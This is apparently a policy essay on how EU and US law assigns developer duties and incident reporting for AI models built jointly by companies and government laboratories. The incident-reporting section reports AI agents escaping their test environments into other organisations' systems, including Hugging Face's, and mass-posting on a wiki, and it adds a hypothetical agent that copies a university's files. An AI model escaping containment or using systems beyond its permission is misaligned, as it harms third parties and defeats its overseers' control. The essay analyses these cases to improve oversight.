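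The definition is harder to apply when twenty organisations share the work. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, issued in July 2025, address this situation. When a consortium develops a model and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission will decide case by case. The guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission will follow them when enforcing the Act, but the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the definition differently.

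Treating the coordinator as the developer gives the regulator one organisation to contact. But the coordinator of an EU-funded project mainly collects reports and distributes funding. It may have no right to inspect another partner's dataset or stop a training run at another partner's computing centre, so it could be responsible for work it doesn't control. It can avoid this only by getting those rights in the consortium agreement before training starts.

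Treating the whole consortium as the provider is also difficult, because a consortium is often just a contract among its members and can't own property or be sued in its own name. The words "other body" may be broad enough to include it, but the Commission would still have to collect any fine from the members, and the Act has no formula for dividing it among them.

### OpenEuroLLM and Apertus

OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, is a project to build open models for European languages. Its 20 participants include universities, companies and public supercomputing centres. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and a leader from AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-directs it. The EU's Digital Europe Programme provides €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget.

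Under the guidelines, Charles University, a Czech public university, would usually be the provider of a model that the project releases under its shared name. It would then have to answer to the Commission for data that a Spanish or Finnish partner gathered. If one of the companies published a version under its own brand before the project did, that company would be more likely than the university to count as the provider of that version.

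The possible fines are large for a university. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit for a small provider is therefore €15 million, about 40 per cent of OpenEuroLLM's whole budget. Fines must be proportionate, so an actual fine would probably be far lower. The article on these fines has no exception for public bodies, whereas for most other fines under the Act, each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

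Apertus is a Swiss model built almost entirely by public institutions. The two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which is part of ETH Zurich. They released its weights, training code and data recipes on 2 September 2025. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers access to it.

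Switzerland isn't in the EU, but the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market. Swisscom probably isn't the provider, because it offers a model that others developed and had already released. That leaves the two institutes, and no EU grant names either as coordinator. Rather than argue over which of them the Act covers, they published documents meant to satisfy it, including a summary of the training data. When the partners are willing to comply, it matters much less which of them is legally the provider.

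According to the European Commission, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Apertus was released a month too late to qualify for this grace period.

#### People who adapt a model

A team that retrains someone else's model can become a provider too. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines treat the team as the provider of the new version if its changes took more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Its duties then cover only the changes. Few adaptations come near this limit, so when a laboratory tunes a company's model on its own records, the company usually remains the only provider. The laboratory would then have no provider duties under the Act, even if its records made the model dangerous.

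If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a European firm that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. That firm would have to summarise training data it has never seen.

### Research, military use and open release

Three exclusions in the EU Act remove some or all of these duties, and joint projects are especially likely to rely on them.

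The Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A laboratory and a company can therefore train and test a model together for years without having to meet most of the Act's duties.

The exclusion for models made solely for scientific research probably doesn't cover a scientific model if anyone can download its weights and a drug company can use them to run its factory. The developers could restrict the licence to research, but the Commission doesn't regard a research-only licence as open source, so they couldn't use the open-source exemption if the research exclusion turned out not to apply.

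The Act's military exclusion covers AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company supplies them. If a company trains a model with a defence ministry and later sells it to hospitals, the Act covers the civilian product because its use is no longer exclusively military. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not the models inside them, though it would be odd for the Act to cover a model supplied only to an army while excluding the system built around it.

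Open release removes less. A provider of a general-purpose model normally has four duties:

- to keep technical documentation for regulators, including how it tested the model and what it found
- to give information to companies that build on the model
- to have a policy for respecting copyright
- to publish a summary of the training data

A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it under a free and open licence. Such a provider also doesn't need to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

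There is a good reason to exempt open models, since outsiders can examine them without asking the provider for documents. But they can't tell from the published weights which tests the developer ran. The exemption removes the duty to record those tests, even though the developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are published.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. If the provider were a foreign government department, the Commission would have to deal with the rules that protect states from each other's authorities.

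### Developers under California and New York law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

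California requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model when releasing it and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to resemble California's law, and it now uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same basic framework in an Illinois bill, SB 315. The penalties are modest for companies of this size. *A view from DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the caps in the three states at between $1 million and $3 million.

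The American definition depends on who trained the model, while the European one depends on whose name is on it. Under California's SB 53, a joint project could therefore have two frontier developers, the party that initiated the training and the party that carried it out. An organisation that only contributes data or tests is not a frontier developer. SB 53 has no rule for dividing duties between two developers. On a cautious reading, each must fulfil all of them, but each could assume that the other will publish the report.

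#### Joint ventures, universities and public bodies

Who counts as a developer under these definitions depends on the meaning of "person". The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined the word with a long list that included joint ventures and ended with any other "nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". That wording would cover a company and a private university training a model together, either separately or as a group, but not a government agency.

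SB 53 has no such list. California's courts presume that general words in a statute don't bind public bodies if binding them would interfere with their sovereign powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" that could be sued under California's False Claims Act, but that the private operators of charter schools were. By analogy, a private company that runs a government laboratory would be a person under SB 53 even if the agency that owns the laboratory would not.

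It is harder to say whether the University of California counts as a developer. The state constitution organises it as a corporation but also protects it from much control by the legislature. Depending on how a word that legislators left undefined is read, the university could have no duties or the full set, because its revenue is far above the $500 million threshold.

New York's 2025 text exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. A company working with an exempt university would keep its own duties. It is debatable whether a university is engaged in academic research when it runs a federal laboratory and trains a model that an agency ordered.

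The revenue test also fits joint projects poorly. It adds up the revenue of affiliates, which are organisations that control one another or have the same owner, and a federal agency doesn't usually control its research partner. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a huge model on a government supercomputer and still count as a small developer, which doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

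### Whether a state can regulate a federal project

Even if a state law has a clear definition of "developer," the US Constitution prevents the state from directly regulating the federal government unless Congress clearly permits it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky couldn't make Army bases and other federal facilities get state air pollution permits, even though Congress had told those facilities to meet state pollution standards. California therefore can't make the Department of Energy publish a safety framework.

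The protection extends to some contractors. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court treated a federally owned nuclear plant in Ohio as protected from direct state regulation even though a private company ran it. The worker won only because Congress had let states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land. The operator of a national laboratory could argue that its work on an AI model there is also protected from direct state regulation.

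A company training the model in its own data centre has a weaker argument. States can generally apply ordinary laws to federal contractors if those laws don't discriminate against the federal government or the people it deals with. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contractors' sick workers at the Hanford nuclear site to get compensation, because the law singled out those contractors. SB 53, by contrast, applies to every developer above the threshold, whoever the customer is.

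A state also can't use a neutral law to overrule a federal choice. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court reversed a contractor's conviction for building at an Air Force base without a state licence, because requiring the licence would have given Arkansas a say over whom the federal government could hire. California's law is fairly safe from this objection because it requires publication rather than a licence. New York's original text was more open to it because it banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

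California's SB 53 also doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and it lets developers remove material from their publications to protect national security. The contract exception matters a great deal for joint models, because a contract that requires a company to keep its test results secret could override the duty to summarise them in public. If the contract has no secrecy terms, the duty remains. An agency and a company can therefore exempt the company from part of the state law through their contract, perhaps without realising it.

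### How much computing power a joint model uses

Many of these duties depend on the number of operations used in training. Developers can estimate it with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It does about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

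Only active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token, count. Large models often consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use just a few for each token. Arcee AI describes its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large model as this kind, and about 13 billion of its parameters are active at a time. If the same proportion of Genesis-Science-1's planned trillion parameters were active, that would be about 33 billion.

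Neither Arcee nor the Department of Energy has published the figures for Genesis-Science-1, so the following calculation rests on assumptions. With 40 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

| Threshold | Operations | Assumed model compared with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU indicator for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 48 times as large |
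| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 48 per cent |
| Frontier model in California and New York | 10²⁶ | 4.8 per cent |

Apertus falls in the same range. All 70 billion parameters of its larger version are active, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who mistakenly counted all trillion parameters, instead of only the active ones, would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ and conclude that the model exceeded every threshold. A model trained on the same 20 trillion tokens would reach the EU's systemic risk threshold at about 83 billion active parameters and California's at about 833 billion.

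The assumed model is far below the American threshold but only a factor of two below the European one. The Commission also counts training after the first stage and computing used to create artificial training data. Practice in Genesis-Science-1's workbenches could take a lot of computing power, and if it used slightly more than the original training did, the total would pass 10²⁵ operations. If the project starts from weights that Arcee has already trained, the operations used to train them count too. Someone in the project therefore has to keep a running total, and if a laboratory and a company each do some of the training, each needs the other's figures to do so.

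### The duties left for Genesis-Science-1

If the assumed figures are about right, the EU Act would treat Genesis-Science-1 as a general-purpose model without systemic risk. If the model had a free and open licence, its provider would need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These duties would apply only if the provider released the model in the EU, which would normally include uploading the weights to a public website that Europeans can use. The Act would not require the provider to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

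The Commission could change this by designating the model as a systemic risk despite its size, for example because of its abilities or the number of businesses using it. It would need evidence about those abilities, but under the open-source exemption the provider doesn't have to keep the documentation that would be the easiest source.

The provider's identity is also uncertain. Arcee AI leads the development and will conduct the release, which makes it the more natural choice. But the model's name comes from a federal programme, and the Department of Energy presents the model on its portal as "Its First Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research". On that description, the Department is having a model developed and releasing it under its own name, which also fits the definition of a provider. Arcee AI calls the project a joint effort. Naming the provider in the release documents wouldn't bind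 the Commission, but it would show who had agreed to take on the provider's duties.

Under the guidelines, the Commission would treat an outside team that adapts the model as a new provider if the team used more than 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the original 4.8 × 10²⁴. A university that tuned the model on 10 billion tokens of chemistry records would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or one part in 2,000 of the original. That is far below the limit, although 10 billion well-chosen tokens could substantially change the model's knowledge of chemistry.

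The U.S. state laws would require nothing, because the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A version trained with more than that would make Arcee a frontier developer, but probably not a large one unless its revenue passed $500 million. The Department of Energy launched the initiative "to produce a new class" of models and arguably initiated the training, but a state can't directly regulate a federal agency.

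A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as AI that controls safety-critical equipment, and assess its effects before using it. The memorandum covers an agency's own use of AI, so it doesn't require an agency to check a model before releasing it for public download. An injured person can't sue to enforce it.

The best argument for the thresholds is that they are easy to apply. A developer can calculate how many operations training will take before it starts, and small projects avoid paperwork designed for the largest companies. But the number of operations is a poor measure of how dangerous a specialised model is. A model trained on laboratory records and practised in running experiments could be more useful to someone making a toxin than a general model trained with ten times the computing power. This weakness matters most in joint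 science projects, because governments bring them the kind of data that other developers can't get.

### The White House Accord

The newest American commitments come from the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

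The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

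These steps are useful, but they set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on New Year's Eve, then release several more models before receiving the first report. The pledges also remain voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a false public claim to have an auditor as deception, but a company that openly abandoned its pledge would be harder to pursue. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

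The Accord doesn't bind federal agencies. Officials helped set the published deadlines, but these apply only to the companies. The task force behind the deadlines includes Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. No agency has promised through the Accord to hire an auditor for a model it helps train, or to let a company's auditor see the classified part of a joint project. An auditor who can examine only the company's part might miss a fault that came from the laboratory's data.

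Arcee didn't sign either, so its work on Genesis-Science-1 isn't covered. At least four of the six signatories also have Genesis Mission memoranda, and an auditor could reasonably ask to examine their joint work. The auditor's access will depend on the terms of the engagement and the agency's confidentiality rules.

### The bills in Congress

Congress is considering three main proposals that would create binding federal duties. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance.

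#### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations. The Act doesn't define "entity", which could in theory cover an agency. But few people would describe the Department of Energy as operating in commerce when it does research, and courts expect Congress to be much clearer when it wants to regulate the government.

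The bill then sorts developers by money, measured over the previous three years:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. An organisation licensed by the government would also assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

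Arcee spent about $20 million on its first four models, one-fiftieth of the lower spending threshold. More importantly, the test counts only costs that the developer and its affiliates have paid or incurred. If a national laboratory contributed $900 million of computing time and a company spent $200 million, the project would cost $1.1 billion, but neither partner would clearly be a large developer. Counting the value of everything that went into the model, whoever paid for it, would close this gap.

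Under both the July text and SB 53, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore give an unfinished model to a laboratory for testing before completing the model's release documents. This is sensible because those documents should include the test results. But the exception could become a loophole if the laboratory's evaluation gradually turned into everyday use.

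The second definition excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk. A company's safety framework therefore needn't address mass deaths from the military's lawful use of its model. The company would still have to consider a thief stealing the weights from a federal laboratory, since the theft isn't the government's lawful activity. It is less clear whether the company must consider a federal scientist losing control of the model during a lawful experiment.

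#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by creating a licensing system. According to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it, as under FRONTIER.

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take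 against outsiders. Most of the act would take 18 months to take effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

The liability rule could help someone injured by a jointly built model, because that person might not have to prove which engineer was careless. Who counts as the developer would still matter, because the developer would also pay for harm that originated in someone else's data.

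A Commerce Department evaluator placed inside a company could watch the company's training runs. If the company were building a model at a national laboratory, the evaluator would need access from the Department of Energy to see the work there and, for some projects, a security clearance.

#### Binding agencies as well as companies

Supporters have presented MONITOR and SAFE as rules for AI companies. Both would bind agencies only if their final wording made that clear. The Department of Energy has already won a case on this point, after Ohio sued it over hazardous waste at its uranium plant in Fernald and sought fines for past violations. Federal environmental laws required government facilities to obey pollution rules and mentioned sanctions, but in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly agreed to let states punish the federal government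 with such fines.

An AI bill that refers only to "developers" in general would therefore probably not cover agencies. This is partly justified, because the President can already order an agency to test a model, and a fine that one part of the government pays another only moves taxpayers' money around. A safety regulator in the Commerce Department might also be a poor judge of a secret weapons project.

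But the President can withdraw an order without public notice, and an agency that wants a model quickly isn't well placed to check its own work. If a bill regulates only the company, the partners also have a reason to give the riskiest tasks to the agency. Congress could instead require any agency that helps train a covered model to meet the same testing standards as the company, with a separate process for classified work. It passed a similar law within six months of the *Ohio* decision, explicitly allowing states to fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste rules.

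## Who must report an incident, and to whom

A model can pass every required test and still fail, and the people who first notice the harm may not work for the organisation that could limit it. No American law sets a single reporting duty for a jointly developed model. Existing duties come from state AI laws, purchasing contracts and the national laboratories' safety rules, and each duty was written for one kind of organisation and one kind of event.

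### The reporting channels

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The statute defines the last two more narrowly. Loss of control must cause death or bodily injury, and evasion must involve the model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

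New York's RAISE Act requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, the report must include the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

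Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines in days. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The Code also covers cyberattacks, which the Act's definition doesn't mention. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

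Suppliers to government may have separate duties. The General Services Administration's March 2026 draft clause would have made them report cybersecurity incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, according to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*. In June the GSA issued a new version that focuses on protecting data in language models, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), so the final clause may not keep the March deadline. The Pentagon's 72-hour rule, by contrast, is already a standard term in defence contracts.

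| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable public authority | Not the report itself; anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
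| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish the report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish the report |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish the report |
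| GSA clause (March draft) | Supplier | Cybersecurity incident | 72 hours | CISA | No duty to publish the report |
| Pentagon cyber clause | Defence contractor | Cyber incident affecting its systems that hold protected defence information, or that information | 72 hours from discovery | Department of Defense | No |
| Energy Department occurrence order (2017) | Laboratory operator | Listed safety, health, environmental and operational events, plus others that managers consider significant | 2 hours from discovery to classify the event; later deadlines depend on severity | Department of Energy | Not as a rule |

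None of these rules requires a company and a laboratory to tell each other about an incident. The Pentagon's clause comes closest, because a subcontractor must give the main contractor the number of any incident report it files. But partners in a research agreement are not contractor and subcontractor.

### The agents that left their test environments

Several companies discovered in 2026 that AI agents had got out of tests and into other organisations' computers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three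 organisations in all. In September, Google reported a similar case involving three companies.

Anthropic's account is the most useful for joint projects because the failure arose between two organisations. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Neither firm noticed. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

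Anthropic acted quickly once it knew about the incidents, but about three months had passed since the first one, and the first two organisations it contacted had noticed nothing. Every fixed deadline in the table runs from the moment someone discovers an incident, so cutting a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would not have shortened that delay. A duty to read the logs of risky tests as they ran might have shortened it.

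OpenAI's other incidents were harder to classify. Its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which the company treated as misalignment (models behaving in ways their developers hadn't intended) rather than a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that such an event fits neither the security category nor the serious-harm category of the EU code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI eventually filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it arrived. The agents had been active in the spring, and OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September. Brussels has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another escape in May, as Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its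 AI Rules Are Enough*.

In the United States, the public learned of these events mainly because the companies or outside researchers chose to publish. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. He appears to be right about California's SB 53, at least where nobody was injured and no model used deception against its developer. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, but they can do so confidentially.

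On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. This is a real improvement on publishing nothing, but OpenAI can change the scheme, and laboratories working with OpenAI have no right under it to be told anything.

### The Commission's inquiry and the research exemption

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, asking about security, outside testing and how providers monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU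 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both remarks, as well as the Commission's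 comparison of an escaped agent to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The Commission gave Soares a broader answer, that a provider's duties run from the start of a large model's pretraining until its retirement. The official's view makes a company accountable only once its agent escapes, while the broader view means the company should have been assessing the risk of an escape all along. A regulator could then ask to see those assessments even if the agent never escaped.

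Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better when the escaped model has not been released. A provider places a product on the market by supplying it, and an accidental escape isn't supply. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape isn't a planned trial. The Commission's case is stronger when the escaped model is already on sale, since the exemption covers only work done before release. The Commission also has the better argument about purpose, because a duty to control dangerous models does little good if it is suspended during the tests in which developers first find out what the models can do.

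*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty to report. An incident in a joint science project is a likely example. If a laboratory and a company train a model for two years before releasing it, and an agent enters a French hospital's computers in the first year, neither partner might have to report it under the Act if Scannell is right. Data protection and computer crime laws could still apply.

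### One event at a national laboratory

Suppose a company and a national laboratory are training an agent on the laboratory's supercomputer. On Monday, one of the company's engineers reads the logs and finds that over the weekend the agent left its test environment and copied files from a university's server, though nobody was hurt.

This probably isn't reportable in California as a model incident. It would be reportable only if the project involved a frontier developer and the event caused an injury or involved the required kind of deception. In the EU, the company might have until Saturday to report a serious cybersecurity breach if the model has systemic risk, the Act applies to it, and the company has signed the EU code. At the size assumed earlier, Genesis-Science-1 would fall below both the American threshold and the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

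Cyber incident rules fit this event poorly because most of them are meant to protect the reporter's own systems. CISA's guidelines tell civilian agencies to report within an hour when their security staff identify a compromise of a federal system. Here the intrusion started from a federal system but damaged someone else's server. A cautious security officer would report it anyway. The Pentagon's clause would apply only if the company held a defence contract containing it and the incident affected the company's own protected systems or data. The university did nothing wrong but may have the strongest duty to report, because state law could require it to notify people whose personal records the agent copied.

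The Department of Energy's order on laboratory occurrences was designed mainly for fires, injuries and radiation leaks. The operator could report the escape under the order's category for other events that concern management, but that depends on a manager's judgement.

The same event can therefore fall under three sets of rules or under none. Who finds out first also matters. On Monday only the company knows, so the operator's two-hour reporting deadline hasn't started to run. It starts when somebody tells the laboratory, and the Department's model research agreement doesn't require the company to do that. If the laboratory's network staff had spotted the traffic first, the Department might have heard that afternoon, but the company might have gone on running other copies, even though it knows most about how the agent was trained.

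If the statement of work required the partners to notify each other of an incident within one day, all the reporting deadlines would start running at nearly the same time, which would fix most of the timing problem. The statement of work should also name the partner that contacts any affected outsider, because otherwise each may wait for the other's lawyers to do it.

### What can hold up a report

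Under the model research agreement, the operator needs the company's permission to share records marked as the company's property, unless a statute requires disclosure. In the example, there may be no such statute, and the logs that would help the university find the intrusion may be marked this way. The agreement could avoid the problem by exempting technical details that a victim needs to protect itself from the permission requirement.

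The partners also have 30 days to object to each other's publications. A detailed public account of an incident is probably a publication, but a confidential notice to a regulator or a victim is not one in the ordinary sense. Anthropic published six days after it identified its incidents, while a laboratory that had to wait out the full review period would have taken 30.

Classification is a harder obstacle. If an agent trained on secret records escapes, its logs may be secret too, and in some cases even the victim's identity might be sensitive. The staff who receive reports in California or Brussels usually can't see classified material, so someone authorized to review it would have to prepare a version without the secrets. This can be quick if the partners have agreed in advance what a bare notice contains, such as the time, the type of system affected and a contact, but it will take much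 longer if reviewers first see the problem on the day of the incident.

Scientists with security clearances usually agree to submit their writing on related subjects for review before publishing it. This review can delay an article about an incident for months. It can't lawfully stop a federal employee from using a channel approved for classified information to report the incident to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing within an agency.

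### Whistleblowers

The rights of an employee who believes the partners are hiding an incident depend on the employer. Federal law protects the Department's staff if they disclose lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A similar law protects employees of federal contractors, including laboratory operators, if they go to Congress, an inspector general, the officials overseeing the contract or a manager responsible for investigating, but not if they go to the press.

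The company's employees may have less protection. A cooperative research agreement is neither a purchase contract nor a grant, so someone who works only under one may not count as a contractor's employee. SB 53 protects staff of frontier developers, but mainly those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happened to read the logs might not qualify. New York's final RAISE Act left out the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, though the state's general labour law protects workers who report certain public dangers.

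So two people working side by side could read the same log and face quite different risks if they reported it. These laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct or serious danger, so either person may be unprotected when reporting an escape in which only a few harmless files were copied, even if the next escape could be much worse.

Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and trainees as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their report was true and described a breach. The dispute over the research exemption makes that belief easier to challenge when the incident happened during a test.

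### Investigation without blame

Aviation handles a similar problem by giving the search for causes to a body that doesn't punish anyone. In the United States, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. The Board determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine an airline; a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, does that. Lawyers can't use the Board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages, though they can generally use its investigators' factual reports. The airline may still have to pay damages, but its engineers can help explain the crash knowing that the Board's conclusions won't be used as evidence against the airline in those lawsuits.

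Since 1976, pilots have been able to report smaller mistakes separately to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident.

A shared AI incident body built on this pattern would suit joint projects because it could hear from the company, the operator and the agency at once, and none of them would control the account of what happened. The Transportation Safety Board already investigates accidents involving private and civilian government aircraft, but not those involving aircraft of the armed forces or intelligence agencies. An AI body could divide its work in the same way, with a security-cleared unit for classified models.

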